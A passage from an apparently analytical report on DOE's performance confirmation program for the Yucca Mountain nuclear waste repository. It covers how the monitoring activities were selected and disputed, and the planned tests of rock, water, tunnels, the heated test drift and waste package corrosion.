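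DOE had still not released the July 2003 rewrite in August 2004, according to a note in the NRC's proceedings. By then the contractor had produced another version, dated April 2004, cut down to the scope and detail needed for the license application. DOE rejected it. A version in August explained more fully why the contractor had chosen each activity and how the program would run. The November 2004 version dealt with DOE's remaining conditions and became the basis for the license application.

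The November additions included a comparison with the new performance assessment. The contractor had selected the activities before that assessment was complete, so the original sensitivity scores were based partly on an older one. Staff from the performance confirmation and performance assessment groups reviewed the twenty activities together and interviewed people who knew the new model. They found that 17 were directly relevant to performance after closure, with medium to high importance or uncertainty. The other three mainly supported the ability to retrieve waste.

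In the comparison, the staff also could not tell whether the plan covered what would happen inside the packages if magma entered the drifts, such as how readily radionuclides would dissolve, spread, or stick to the remaining materials. DOE changed the laboratory tests of the waste to cover these questions rather than adding a new activity. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Yucca Mountain Repository License Application Safety Analysis Report* (2008) dates a review with the same outcome to 2005, although the November 2004 plan already contains it.

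DOE repeated the exercise in 2007 and 2008, using the version of the performance assessment that supported its application. In February 2008 it attached an addendum to the 2004 plan instead of rewriting it. An appendix to the addendum compared the activities with the model's sensitivity results and with the features DOE credited in each barrier. DOE concluded that the twenty activities were sufficient and that the program would provide information on the parameters that mattered most to risk. It again added none, but said it would keep reassessing the activities and might add or drop some later.

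It is somewhat reassuring that the list held up when the model changed. But reviewers were checking whether the activities matched the model, and many of the answers came from people who worked on it. The reviews were a good way to find a parameter the program had overlooked, but they were unlikely to reveal a process missing from the model.

### Disputes over the program's scope

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization supported by the electricity industry, had argued for a similar ranking before DOE adopted one. Its *Performance Confirmation for the Candidate Yucca Mountain Repository* (2000) recommended giving priority to features and processes that strongly affect long-term performance and remain uncertain. Two of DOE's three criteria match that advice. The 2004 plan also follows EPRI's 2001 eight-stage procedure, which runs from choosing parameters to recommending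 corrective action.

EPRI also criticized DOE's stated aim of showing that the repository would behave "as expected". DOE had deliberately used pessimistic assumptions in many of its models, so accurate measurements would often show the repository performing better than predicted. EPRI thought DOE should use some long-term tests to remove these pessimistic assumptions, along with a few optimistic ones, and should expect the basis for the license to change as a result.

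DOE accepted this only in part. The 2004 plan puts most tests of pessimistic assumptions in the same voluntary category as the volcano drilling. Whipple gave a practical reason for caution at the workshop. A fully realistic estimate has about an even chance of being wrong in the unsafe direction, which is risky for an applicant in a contested licensing case. But Wendell Weart, who had worked on DOE's repository for defense waste in New Mexico, warned that pessimistic assumptions are very hard to change once they are part of a long program.

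EPRI and the state of Nevada disagreed completely about the strength of DOE's evidence, but both thought DOE's case for permission to build should stand without performance confirmation. EPRI thought the existing evidence was already enough, so it did not want the program to be a prerequisite. Steve Frishman, who represented Nevada at the workshop, wanted the NRC to give the program no weight in deciding whether to allow construction. He, too, objected to moving unfinished site work into the program.

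The NRC's Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste wrote to the agency's chairman on October 1, 2003, that planning for performance confirmation was "relatively immature", and criticized the NRC staff for waiting for DOE to propose something. The committee wanted the staff to give guidance early and to tell DOE about unnecessary tests as well as missing ones. It also wanted the program to focus on areas where the performance assessment rested "more on assumptions than on evidence", and to include some tests on matters of unusual public concern even if they ranked low on risk.

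The 2004 plan repeats parts of this letter almost word for word, including its remarks on flexibility and on directing resources to whatever matters most to performance. In the passage about assumptions, however, Bechtel SAIC refers to areas where uncertainties in the assessment result in high potential risk. This covers less, because a model can show an uncertainty as risky only if the modelers have included it. Neither the three scoring criteria nor the later review questions include public concern.

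Outsiders also had little part in the selection. The scorers were the project's own scientists and managers. LeCain and colleagues point out that this gave the analysis the most current technical knowledge. Nye County, where the repository would be, wanted qualified independent groups to review the plans and do some of the work. John Walton, a university researcher who advised the county, warned that work done entirely inside the project would suffer from "group think".

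Robert Bernero, a retired NRC official on the workshop's expert panel, defended the program. He found the decision analysis logical and its result reasonable, but he objected to the description of portfolio A as the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator, because he thought an applicant should propose what it believes is right.

### What a model-based choice can miss

The most serious objection concerns the sensitivity criterion. DOE judged which parameters mattered largely from its understanding of the same repository models that the program was supposed to test. If the modelers had left out a fast path for water through the rock, measurements that could reveal it might score poorly because the model gave them no importance. Whipple said at the workshop that if the model is totally wrong, its sensitivities are unreliable too.

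B. John Garrick, who chaired the advisory committee, had more faith in the models. He compared the repository to a pond with rocks sticking out of it. Removing the biggest rock lowers the water and exposes others, but eventually the remaining rocks are so small that removing one makes no difference. He argued that a competent performance assessment identifies these small rocks and that nobody needs to measure them. Bernero replied, in effect, that a barrier that seems minor while the waste packages are intact may become very important if they fail. He wanted the program to look broadly enough to find flaws in models that DOE believed to be correct.

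DOE's and the NRC's models ranked one barrier differently. At the workshop, John Kessler of EPRI observed that DOE treated the rock and sediment below the water table as relatively unimportant, while the NRC considered them important. Timothy McCartin of the NRC explained that sediment there could delay neptunium, often the largest contributor to the dose, by anything from a few centuries to more than 100,000 years. The NRC was considering what that barrier could do, while DOE's assessment gave more weight to the barriers radionuclides would have to pass first.

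Walton showed that even a sound model can mislead people about what to measure. He ran a simplified performance assessment 1,000 times, then widened the uncertainty in one input and ran it again. The peak of the average dose fell because the individual runs peaked at more widely scattered times, which flattened the average curve. In such a case, DOE would appear to improve its result by knowing less, and a manager would have little incentive to pay for better data. Walton noted that widening the uncertainty in other inputs can raise the dose instead, so nobody can tell the direction in advance.

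DOE's method partly guarded against these problems. The scorers considered each barrier separately as well as the whole repository, so a parameter could score well even if another barrier hid its effect on the dose. They also rated how much a change in the parameter would affect the conceptual model, the basic picture of how a process works. The 2004 plan added a group of specialists from different testing programs who would review the results together and could propose new tests.

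Because DOE scaled utility by accuracy, a vital parameter that was almost impossible to measure could rank below a minor one that was easy to measure. At the workshop, Kessler asked Whipple what DOE should do about such parameters. Whipple gave the example of corrosion of the package metals. He doubted that measurements could settle whether the models were right, but he thought DOE should keep trying, perhaps by sending a robot into the drifts after five years to collect dust from the packages. Corrosion tests and dust monitoring were both among the twenty activities DOE chose.

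## Monitoring the rock, the water and the tunnels

Twelve of DOE's twenty activities concern the mountain and the planned tunnels and seals. The other eight concern the waste, the metal parts around it and the heated test drift. Nine of the twelve continue or extend work from site characterization, according to LeCain and colleagues. When DOE applied for a license, it had written detailed test plans for only three of the twelve (precipitation, seismicity and construction effects). It described the rest in general terms and kept the option of changing the methods.

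| Activity | What DOE would measure | Assumption it checks | Start and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation monitoring | Rate and amount of rain and snow | Rainfall fed into the infiltration model | Site characterization to closure |
| Seepage monitoring | Place, rate, amount and chemistry of drips | How much water enters a drift, and where | Site characterization to closure |
| Subsurface water and rock testing | Chloride and isotopes in water, rock and fracture minerals | How much water moves through the rock, and whether some takes fast paths | Site characterization to end of construction |
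| Unsaturated zone testing | Sorption and flow in fractured rock | Sorption coefficients for the host rock | Early tests in site characterization; main tests from construction to early emplacement |
| Saturated zone monitoring | Water levels, chemistry and radionuclides in wells | Chemistry and flow in the groundwater model | Site characterization to closure |
| Saturated zone fault testing | Flow and tracer movement in and around faults | Whether faults speed, block or redirect groundwater | Begins in construction; phases of 1 to 3 years |
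| Saturated zone alluvium testing | Flow and tracer movement in sediment | Speed of radionuclides on the last part of the path | Began in site characterization; DOE could resume it at any time for 1 to 3 years |
| Drift inspection | Rockfall, drips, temperature, positions of rails and packages | Drifts stay stable and crews can retrieve the waste | Start of operations to closure |
| Subsurface mapping | Fractures, faults, rock layers and cavities | The three-dimensional geologic model | Start of construction until crews finish excavating |
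| Seismicity monitoring | Size, place and ground motion of earthquakes | How often earthquakes of each size occur | Site characterization to closure |
| Construction effects monitoring | Movement of tunnel walls | Stiffness of the rock and stability of the openings | Site characterization until waste arrives in each emplacement drift; to closure in main tunnels and shafts |
| Seal and backfill testing | Permeability of seals, placement of backfill | Seals and backfill meet their design requirements | Laboratory tests early in construction; field tests before DOE applies to close |

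### Water above the repository

DOE planned to use six existing weather stations to check the rainfall figures in its models. Those models assume average precipitation of about 190 to 300 millimeters a year, a range that covers both the present climate and wetter future ones. About a tenth of this or less becomes infiltration, and the rest evaporates, runs off or is taken up by plant roots.

Rain gauges therefore measure rainfall, the largest number in the calculation, but not infiltration, which matters most to the repository. The rainfall figure could be right and the infiltration figure still wrong by half. The gauges also cannot test the wetter climates in the models, because DOE expected rainfall before closure to stay within the present range.

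Chloride in the rock gives a more direct estimate. Rain carries a little chloride into the ground, and evaporation and plants remove water but leave the chloride behind. The less water gets through, the saltier it becomes. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

infiltration = precipitation × (chloride in precipitation ÷ chloride in the rock's water)

If 200 millimeters of rain fall in a year with 0.5 milligrams of chloride per liter, and water from a rock core contains 10 milligrams per liter, infiltration is about 10 millimeters a year. DOE planned to take cores from the repository tunnels, extract their water and measure its chloride. Earlier samples had shown that the chloride concentration varied from place to place.

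This calculation requires a value for the chloride in rain. DOE originally listed precipitation chemistry as a possible measurement, but later told the NRC that the test plan would cover only precipitation rate and quantity. The NRC staff accepted this because those two measurements give the largest amount of water that could enter the models. The staff did not discuss the chloride calculation. DOE would have needed rain chemistry from older records or another program for it.

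The same rock samples could reveal paths that carry water down quickly. Nuclear weapons tests released isotopes such as tritium and chlorine-36 into the atmosphere, so finding them at repository depth would mean that some water had travelled there from the surface within a few decades. Before licensing, scientists disputed a finding of chlorine-36 from weapons tests at that depth. DOE also planned to date the minerals that water had left in fractures, because they record how water moved over much longer periods. It would look for thick coatings, which suggest that a lot of water had passed.

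### Seepage and what a drip would mean

Water in damp rock clings to the walls of pores and narrow fractures, and this capillary force is stronger in narrower spaces. A fracture a tenth of a millimeter wide can hold up a column of water about 15 centimeters high, while a drift 5.5 meters across has almost no capillary pull. Water that reaches the roof of a drift therefore tends to stay in the rock.

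As more water arrives, it builds up above the drift's roof and its pressure rises, which pushes it sideways through connected fractures until it can drain down past the walls. Water drips into the drift only where it arrives faster than the rock can carry it sideways, so that its pressure at the roof reaches the air pressure in the drift. Wide fractures, poor sideways connections and concentrated flow from above all make dripping more likely.

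DOE counted only dripping water as seepage. Water that evaporates at the rock surface or runs down the wall as a film would not fall on a drip shield. A damp patch on the wall would therefore not count as seepage, though it would show that water was reaching the drift.

Ventilation dries the rock, so a dry roof in a ventilated drift is weak evidence of how the drift would behave after closure. A drip there would be stronger evidence, because water would have to arrive faster than the air could remove it. DOE therefore planned to watch for drips with remote cameras in sealed, unventilated alcoves, which are small side chambers off the tunnels.

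A drip in a sealed alcove would not by itself contradict DOE's models. According to DOE, models and evidence from natural analogs indicated that seepage would reach only a fraction of the drip shields in the present climate. DOE would have to compare the number and rate of drips with the predicted pattern, and a few alcoves could test that pattern only roughly. For example, if a model predicts drips at 10 percent of locations, ten randomly chosen alcoves would all stay dry about 35 percent of the time. If the true share were 30 percent, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time. Ten dry alcoves would be good evidence against 30 percent, but could not distinguish 10 percent from 5 percent.

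A drip would be more surprising in the heated test drift, where DOE's models predicted no seepage. DOE expected heat from the waste to keep liquid water out of the emplacement drifts for several hundred years after closure. A persistent drip from the rock would suggest that water could get through the hot zone, or that the rock there was cooler than predicted.

DOE would also analyze the water, because its chemistry affects how fast metal corrodes. The analysis could help show where the water came from, since condensation contains far less dissolved salt than water that has spent years in the rock.

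The timing of the drips would also help test DOE's models of the Paintbrush nonwelded unit, a layer of softer rock between the surface and the repository in which water moves mostly through pores instead of fractures. In its models, DOE assumes that this layer smooths out pulses of water from storms, so the flow below it is fairly steady. If drips increased soon after heavy rain, that would suggest some water was bypassing the layer. DOE chose to keep its precipitation record partly to compare it with seepage.

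### Sorption in the rock below

Between 215 and 365 meters of unsaturated rock lie under the repository. Some radionuclides would stick to minerals there, a process called sorption. DOE's models represent sorption with a coefficient, Kd, the amount of a substance held by each gram of rock divided by the amount dissolved in each milliliter of adjacent water. If a gram of rock holds five times as much as a milliliter of water, Kd is 5 milliliters per gram.

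Kd determines how far a radionuclide lags behind the water. The usual formula is:

R = 1 + (ρ ÷ θ) × Kd

Here R is the retardation factor, ρ is the density of the dry rock in grams per milliliter, and θ is the share of the rock's volume that water fills. With a density of 2 and a water content of 0.2, a Kd of 1 gives an R of 11, so the radionuclide travels at one-eleventh of the water's speed. A Kd of 5 gives an R of 51. A substance with a Kd of zero moves as fast as the water.

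The coefficient matters most for long-lived radionuclides that sorb, such as plutonium and neptunium, which DOE expected the lower natural barrier to delay by thousands of years. Cesium and strontium would decay almost completely before they could get through the barrier. Technetium and iodine hardly sorb, so a better estimate of Kd would change little for them.

Laboratories usually measure Kd by mixing rock with a solution until the amounts on the rock and in the water stop changing. The formula assumes the same balance underground. In the hard, welded rock below the drifts, however, water moves mainly through fractures. It may touch only the fracture walls and pass before reaching that balance, in which case the laboratory value would overstate the delay. Fractures are also hard to sample, which makes them difficult to test in a laboratory.

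DOE had already studied the softer, nonwelded layers, so it planned new tests in the fractured rock around the repository. It would run at least one test in each of the two main rock units that would house the drifts. Geologists would first map the fractures in an alcove, then inject air and release water to find which boreholes were connected. After filling the local fractures with water, they would release tracers, harmless dissolved substances that sorb either strongly or weakly, from the upper boreholes and track their movement.

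The field value is calculated from the two tracers' travel times. If a non-sorbing tracer arrives after 2 days and a sorbing one after 22 days, R is 11, and the density and water content then give Kd. DOE would compare this with laboratory values for the same tracer and rock, and with the values in its models. Agreement would support the use of laboratory data. If the field value were much lower, the laboratory values for radionuclides in that rock would also be in doubt, including values for radionuclides that nobody could test underground.

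The result may not apply directly to radionuclides, because a tracer may not behave exactly like neptunium. For its tests in the sediments farther south, DOE planned laboratory experiments to compare the sorption of tracers with that of radionuclides. These experiments would show how well each tracer represents the radionuclide, while the field test would check how well laboratory values transfer to real rock.

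These tests would still leave doubts about the whole path. Filling the fractures with water, in rock that is normally only damp, exposes more of the fracture surface to the tracer but may also make the water move faster, so the error could be in either direction. The tests would also cover only the distance between boreholes in an alcove, while a radionuclide would have to cross hundreds of meters of rock to reach the water table.

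### Faults and sediment below the water table

Groundwater under the mountain moves through volcanic rock and then through alluvium, or loose sediment. Faults cut the volcanic rock, and DOE had found that some block groundwater and others channel it. DOE therefore planned to test a major fault, possibly the Solitario Canyon fault, by drilling three new boreholes in and across it, and to run similar tests at a second site in the direction of groundwater flow.

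Inflatable plugs would divide each borehole into sections. DOE would pump water from one section and measure the response in the others, then inject tracers to see where they went. A stronger response in one direction would show that the fault affects the direction of flow. DOE planned to take some of its expected values from published studies of similar rock elsewhere, so a difference between measured and expected values might mean only that this fault differs from the rock in those studies.

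The tests in alluvium would use an existing group of wells, the Alluvial Testing Complex, about 18 kilometers from the mountain and close to the boundary beyond which the dose limits apply. Water moves more slowly in alluvium than in fractured rock because alluvium has more connected space for it to fill. The water's average speed is the flow through each square meter divided by the share of the volume open to flow. For a flow of 1 meter a year, an open share of 0.2 gives a speed of 5 meters a year, while a share of 0.001 gives 1,000 meters a year. A tracer test measures travel time directly, so it can show whether DOE assumed a realistic share.

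### What clean wells could show

DOE also planned to sample site wells and Nye County wells for radionuclides until closure, usually every year or two. It expected to find none from the repository. DOE thought a package was unlikely to fail before closure. Even if one did, DOE expected the rock and alluvium to delay the most mobile radionuclides by hundreds to thousands of years, longer than the monitoring would last.

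The U.S. Department of Energy described this activity as an indirect confirmation of the engineered barrier and of the rock below it, which overstates what the radionuclide measurements can show. If a package leaked in its first decade but the rock delayed the leak as predicted, the wells would stay clean. They would also stay clean if the rock let water through far too quickly but no package had leaked. Clean wells would be evidence only against an early leak combined with a very fast path to a sampled well.

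Clean samples would change a reasonable person's view very little, because they support DOE's models only to the extent that badly wrong models would probably have led to a detection. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the models are badly wrong, and that badly wrong models would lead to a detection within a century only 1 percent of the time. After a century of clean samples, that 10 percent should fall to about 9.9 percent. If badly wrong models would lead to a detection half the time, the same samples would cut it to about 5 percent.

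DOE still had good reasons to take the samples. Its models predicted that a detection was very unlikely, so a detection would be far more informative than a clean sample. To interpret one, DOE would need to know what was in the groundwater beforehand, and years of clean samples would provide that record. It would also need to rule out other sources, so the plan included wells upgradient of the repository, where radionuclides from nuclear testing might arrive first.

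Ordinary chemical measurements of the same water samples could give better evidence. DOE planned to measure pH, which indicates acidity, and Eh, which indicates how strongly the water tends to oxidize dissolved substances. Both affect how well radionuclides dissolve and how strongly they stick to minerals. The NRC staff observed that a change in either one could significantly change the estimated dose, depending on its size and direction. Unlike the search for leaked radionuclides, these measurements could reveal a wrong model input within a few years.

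### Movement in the rock and tunnels

Five activities involving the water or the waste depend on knowing what rock DOE dug through, and subsurface mapping would identify it during construction. Geologists would record the fractures, faults, boundaries between layers and lithophysae (cavities left by gas when the volcanic rock cooled), and compare them with the geologic model built from surface work, boreholes and the exploratory tunnels. They would map the main tunnels after the permanent rock supports were installed, and these supports could hide part of the surface.

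Construction effects monitoring measures how far tunnel walls move after excavation. The instruments include pins fixed to opposite walls and extensometers, which are rods or tapes that detect small changes in distance. DOE would use the movement to calculate the stiffness of the rock mass, including its fractures. This stiffness has to be measured on site because a laboratory sample of solid rock is usually much stiffer than the fractured rock mass.

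For a round tunnel in uniform rock under equal pressure from every side, the movement of the wall is:

u = (1 + ν) × p × a ÷ E

Here p is the pressure in the rock, a is the tunnel's radius, E is the stiffness and ν, about 0.2 for many rocks, describes how much a material bulges when squeezed. At a depth of 300 meters, the pressure is roughly 7 megapascals. With a stiffness of 15 gigapascals, the wall of an emplacement drift would move about 1.5 millimeters, and half that stiffness would double the movement. DOE would have to calculate or assume the pressure, so an error in the pressure would cause an error in the calculated stiffness.

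This monitoring would stop in each emplacement drift when the waste arrived, so it would cover the rock only before heating. DOE planned to then inspect selected drifts with remotely operated camera vehicles, looking for fallen rock, sagging supports, shifted packages and bent rails, and checking that enough space remained to pull a package out. The results of both activities bear mainly on whether DOE could retrieve the waste, and only indirectly on doses after closure.

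DOE had some experience with remote inspection from the Drift Scale Test, a large heating experiment in the exploratory tunnels. An insulated camera traveled along a 50-meter heated drift and took video and infrared images. The test used electric heaters, so the camera did not have to withstand radiation from waste. DOE considered the basic technology available but said it would need further development for hot, radioactive drifts. The NRC staff noted that no suitable monitoring device existed. They accepted the plan anyway because the Commission did not want to limit DOE's choice of future methods and the rule did not require finished test plans before construction. That is reasonable for equipment that DOE would need years later, although the staff could not judge whether it would work.

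If an earthquake's estimated ground motion at the repository passed a set value, teams would walk through the accessible tunnels to look for damage, especially at faults, in unusual rock and in places flagged during other activities. DOE would also compare new earthquakes with a catalog of past ones within 300 kilometers of the site. With a century of records, DOE could test the predicted frequency of small and moderate earthquakes fairly well, but the records would contain few or none of the very rare, large ones that matter over thousands of years.

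### Seals and backfill

DOE planned to fill the ramps and shafts along their full length at closure, fill and plug the boreholes, and leave the emplacement drifts open. It planned to put seals where highly fractured rock met less fractured rock, so that water would drain into the fractures instead of continuing down the opening. Laboratory tests of borehole seals and field tests of ramp and shaft seals would measure how easily water and air could pass through them. Crews would also test how well they could place and compact the backfill.

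The seal and backfill tests are in the program mostly because Subpart F requires them. DOE's analysis found that closing the shafts, ramps and boreholes was not important to barrier performance, and DOE planned to scale the testing accordingly. It expected to take its baseline from the engineering literature, which has plentiful data on backfill. The tests would still be worth doing, because DOE also expected the seals to limit water entering the repository.

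### Testing without damaging the repository

Several of the twelve activities could conflict with Subpart F's ban on tests that harm the repository. Each monitoring borehole DOE drills adds another opening to seal. A borehole in the alluvium 18 kilometers away poses little threat to the waste. One directly under the drifts could detect a leak earlier, but it would pierce the rock that is supposed to delay the leak.

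Tracers create a different risk, because the water that carries them may wet the rock and the residue they leave can confuse later measurements. DOE had seen a mild version of this in the exploratory tunnels, where evaporated construction water left some of the salts in the dust. A team that injected a chloride tracer could ruin the measurements of another team using chloride to estimate infiltration nearby. Each test plan therefore had to list the tracers, fluids and other materials the team would use.

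The observation drift is the largest intrusion. DOE planned to dig it below the heated test drift and drill boreholes from it into the surrounding rock, so that instruments could record changes in temperature and moisture from outside the hot drift. This would give a far better view than cameras could, but the drift and its boreholes would occupy rock that DOE also counted on to slow radionuclides. They might also drain or divert water from its modeled path, which would make the test drift less like the others.

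Bechtel SAIC assessed the possible harm from each activity in its description, and DOE did not expect any of the twenty to affect the repository's performance. DOE also promised to study each test in detail before starting it, checking for effects on waste isolation and interference with other tests. It noted that sampling for the seal tests would disturb only a small area and that it could do some of the work outside the repository.

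The NRC staff found that this process met the rule. In effect they approved a commitment to check for harm, since DOE had not yet chosen most of the locations, borehole layouts or tracers. They reviewed the individual activities in similarly general terms, considering whether DOE had chosen suitable things to measure and a suitable source of expected values, but not whether a test would be sensitive enough to reveal an error. Several findings use almost the same wording, and the one on saturated zone monitoring names the wrong activity. The rule required only a description of the program at this stage, so the staff could leave the harder questions to the later test plans.

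Most of those plans never appeared. On February 26, 2010, DOE told the NRC that it would stop its performance confirmation work, including data collection at the site. The NRC staff concluded that this did not affect the evidence in the application, and that DOE would have to carry out the program if the NRC ever authorized construction. DOE could still measure undisturbed rock before digging new drifts, but its own rainfall and earthquake records would have a gap of more than 16 years, which it could fill only with data from others.

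## Testing waste packages under conditions expected after closure

The remaining eight activities concern the waste, the metal around it and the conditions that metal would have to withstand. Fans would keep the drifts fairly cool and dry until closure, but the sealed drifts would then become hot and later humid. A package that looked new after a century in ventilated drifts would therefore give DOE little evidence of how long packages would last after closure.

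### The thermally accelerated drift

In its *Yucca Mountain Repository License Application* (2008), the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) planned to load one drift with real waste packages early in the emplacement period and leave it unventilated. Heat from the decaying waste would then bring the drift to the high temperatures expected after closure while the rest of the repository was still open. DOE called this the thermally accelerated drift.

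A package sealed in a drift from the start would heat the rock much more strongly than the same package at closure. In the first century or so, much of the heat from spent fuel comes from cesium-137 and strontium-90, which lose half their radioactivity about every 30 years. After 50 years of ventilation, these two would give off only about a third of their original heat. To reproduce the temperatures expected after closure, DOE would have to choose cooler waste or let in some air.

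DOE was designing the repository to keep the drift wall below 200°C and the rock midway between neighboring drifts below 96°C, about the boiling point of water at that elevation. According to *Thermal Response Evaluation of Yucca Mountain*, a 2008 study by the federal Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, which reviews DOE's technical work, dropping the 96°C limit would let DOE end ventilation about 25 years sooner. Dropping the limit would also change the conditions the test drift had to reproduce. The study found that peak temperatures depend strongly on how well the rock conducts heat, so DOE could miss its target temperature even with the right packages.

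Nobody could enter the hot drift to adjust an instrument, so crews would place the sensors in the surrounding rock from the cooler observation drift below.

| Activity | What DOE would measure | Assumption it checks | Start and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermally accelerated drift near-field monitoring | Temperature, moisture, water chemistry, permeability and movement in the surrounding rock | Models of how heat changes the rock and its water | Operations to closure |
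| Thermally accelerated drift in-drift environment monitoring | Temperature, humidity, gases, water films, microbes and radiation effects | Models of the air and water around the packages | Operations to closure |
| Thermally accelerated drift thermal-mechanical monitoring | Shape of the drift; condition of its floor, rails, supports and package pallets | Heated drifts stay stable and crews can retrieve the waste | From loading of the test drift to closure |
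| Dust buildup monitoring | Amount and composition of dust on packages, shields, rails and supports | Dust causes no significant corrosion | Sampling in site characterization, then during operations |
| Waste package monitoring | Visible corrosion, possibly internal pressure | Packages stay intact | Early emplacement until no longer practical |
| Corrosion testing | Weight loss, electrical potentials, cracking and changes in the alloys | Laboratory corrosion rates and models | Site characterization to closure |
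| Corrosion testing of thermally accelerated drift samples | The same properties, on samples from the hot drift | Corrosion models hold underground | Several years of exposure, or until closure |
| Waste form testing | Release of radionuclides and water chemistry in mock packages | How the waste behaves after water gets in | Site characterization until at least early emplacement |

When DOE compared its program with the rule, it listed two of the hot-drift activities, near-field and thermal-mechanical monitoring, under Subpart F's requirement for early heat tests. Neither could start until waste packages were in the drift, so the only heat tests DOE could cite before then were those it had run with electric heaters during site characterization.

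### What DOE would watch in the hot drift

Near-field monitoring covers the rock around the drift. Heat turns water in the rock to steam, which moves outward through fractures and condenses in cooler rock. The condensed water then drains away or flows back toward the heat. As it moves, it dissolves minerals in some places and deposits them in others, which can open some fractures and plug others. The rock also expands as it heats, squeezing fractures shut. DOE modeled these processes together because they affect one another and jointly determine how much water can later seep into the drift.

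Crews would take cores before heating to measure the rock's original moisture and chemistry. They would then record changes through the boreholes, including changes in how easily air passed through the fractures. DOE would compare the readings with the ranges in its models.

In-drift environment monitoring covers the air and water next to the packages. A package can get wet even if no water drips from the rock, because vapor can travel along a drift and condense on a cooler surface. Radiation can also split water and air into reactive substances that affect corrosion. DOE would track both effects, along with gases, microbes and films of water too thin to drip.

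A camera could miss a drip that evaporated before it landed, so DOE also considered monitoring the air leaving the drift for sudden changes in temperature and humidity. The NRC staff noted that DOE could use such readings to estimate how much seepage had evaporated. The estimate would be a total for the whole drift.

Thermal-mechanical monitoring deals with the shape of the tunnel. Rock that has no room to expand builds up stress as it warms. In the simplest case, where something blocks the expansion in one direction, the added stress is:

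stress = E × α × ΔT

Here E is the stiffness of the rock, α is the fraction by which it expands per degree, and ΔT is the rise in temperature. With a stiffness of 15 gigapascals, an expansion of 10 millionths per degree and a rise of 100°C, the added stress is 15 megapascals. This is about twice the stress from the weight of the rock above the repository, so heating might cause rock to fall from a drift that was stable when cool.

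Engineers normally measure a tunnel with pins and tapes, but waste packages would be in the way, so DOE planned to use cameras and lasers instead. The cameras and lasers would also show whether rails had bent or packages had shifted. DOE would need to know this because it would still have to be able to retrieve the packages in the test drift.

### The Drift Scale Test as a precedent

DOE had already heated a tunnel in the mountain for the Drift Scale Test, the largest of three heater experiments. The Yucca Mountain Project designed it to study thermal, mechanical, hydrological and chemical processes in the rock around the waste, and how they interact. One of the smaller experiments heated a large block of rock at Fran Ridge, near the mountain. The *Single-heater test final report* describes the other, in which a 5-meter heater warmed a pillar of rock in the exploratory tunnels for about nine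 months and the team monitored the rock for another nine months as it cooled. The single-heater test was partly a rehearsal for the Drift Scale Test.

For the larger test, the team put nine heaters the size of waste containers in a drift 47.5 meters long and 5 meters across, and fifty rod heaters, each 11 meters long, in boreholes in the side walls to simulate heat from neighboring drifts. Together the heaters supplied about 185 kilowatts, according to Tsang, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2003) in *The Cooling Phase of the Yucca Mountain Heater Test*. The team switched them on in December 1997 and aimed to keep the walls below 200°C. It ended the heating on January 14, 2002, according to the Yucca Mountain Project's *Thermal Testing Measurements Report*, and let the rock cool naturally.

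Before the test, the designers calculated that four years of heating would dry the rock to a depth of about 10 meters around the drift. If the dry zone were a cylinder and water filled a tenth of the rock's volume, the heat would displace roughly 2,200 cubic meters of water. Models of seepage after closure have to account for where that water goes and whether it returns as the rock cools.

DOE used the test's measurements to validate its model of how heat, water and chemistry interact in the rock. *Analysis of Thermally Induced Changes in Fractured Rock Permeability during Eight Years* (Rutqvist, Freifeld and colleagues, 2008) examined how easily fluids could pass through the fractures as the rock warmed and then cooled. The cooling years matter because a fracture that closes under heat may or may not reopen, and only a permanent change would affect seepage after the repository cools.

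The team also found that conditions in a heated drift depend on its seal. While the bulkhead, the wall closing off the heated section, was unsealed, rock temperatures fell by 2 to 5°C and strain (the stretching or squeezing of the rock) fell by as much as 15 percent, until the team sealed it again. DOE planned to remove corrosion samples periodically from the thermally accelerated drift. Each removal could disturb the temperature and humidity that the drift was supposed to maintain, unless crews could take out the samples without opening the seal.

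The Drift Scale Test showed that DOE could heat a tunnel for years, keep instruments running and learn from the results. It is less useful as evidence about waste packages, because the heaters gave off no radiation and DOE had not exposed corrosion samples underground in the way it now planned. The test also covered only one of the two main rock units that would house the repository, and it heated the rock for four years instead of centuries.

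### Gaps in the plan for the hot drift

DOE acknowledged that it had no established baseline for any of the three monitoring activities in the hot drift. It could start with results from the Drift Scale Test, but it had no data on conditions created by real packages. For the near-field rock, it also lacked a baseline for any rock unit other than the one it had heated.

This objection is weaker than it may sound, because nobody could have measured conditions around real packages before any existed. DOE could still calculate the values it expected and record them before heating the drift. It might instead settle on the expected values after seeing the first readings, and it would then be fitting a model to the data instead of testing it. DOE told the NRC that it would provide each test plan before starting the test, which would reduce this risk.

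The instruments were a harder problem. DOE had yet to develop cameras and sensors that could withstand the heat and radiation in either the ordinary drifts or the hot drift, but an instrument failure would matter more in the hot drift. In an ordinary drift, a crew could send in a better camera on the next inspection, whereas a few years of lost readings in the hot drift might include the period when temperatures changed fastest. Sensors in boreholes from the observation drift would be easier to replace, so the record of the rock would probably be more complete than the record of the air around the packages.

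DOE's application does not say when DOE would install drip shields in the test drift, although it does mention monitoring their condition there. Installing them would make the test more like the closed repository and let DOE see how they changed the humidity and temperature underneath, but they would hide the packages from the cameras. DOE could have covered some packages and left others bare, but it would then have had fewer of each to compare.

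DOE also said it would evaluate the materials and design of the shields, as Subpart F requires. But none of the twenty activities subjects a complete shield to falling rock or dripping water, and the corrosion tests cover only samples of the shields' titanium.

The biggest limitation is time. DOE expected the hot, dry stage to last several hundred years. A test drift that stayed hot for 90 years would still be in this stage when DOE applied to close the repository, so it could test the models of the hot stage but not show what happens when water returns. DOE could learn more about the return of water by cooling the drift partway through, as the Drift Scale Test team did. But cooling within a few decades would be much faster than in the closed repository and would leave less time for minerals to form in the fractures.

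DOE's application describes one thermally accelerated drift, although Bechtel SAIC's 2004 plan sometimes used the plural. With only one such drift, the drifts beside it would be cooler than after closure, because DOE would still be ventilating them. Heat would escape sideways more easily, and the rock between the drifts would probably stay cooler and wetter than DOE's models predicted for the closed repository.

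### Dust on the packages

Some salts in dust can absorb moisture from the air and dissolve in it, a process called deliquescence. This can leave a film of brine on metal at a humidity where a clean surface would stay dry. Corrosion might therefore start in parts of the hot drifts even without dripping water.

DOE had sampled dust in the exploratory tunnels. Most of it was rock ground to powder by excavation, and less than 0.5 percent was water-soluble salts. The salts came from the atmosphere, from water in the rock and from construction water that had evaporated. They included chloride, which can attack the protective film on nickel alloys, and nitrate, which tends to counteract chloride. How corrosive a brine is therefore depends on the ratio of nitrate to chloride as well as on the total amount of salt.

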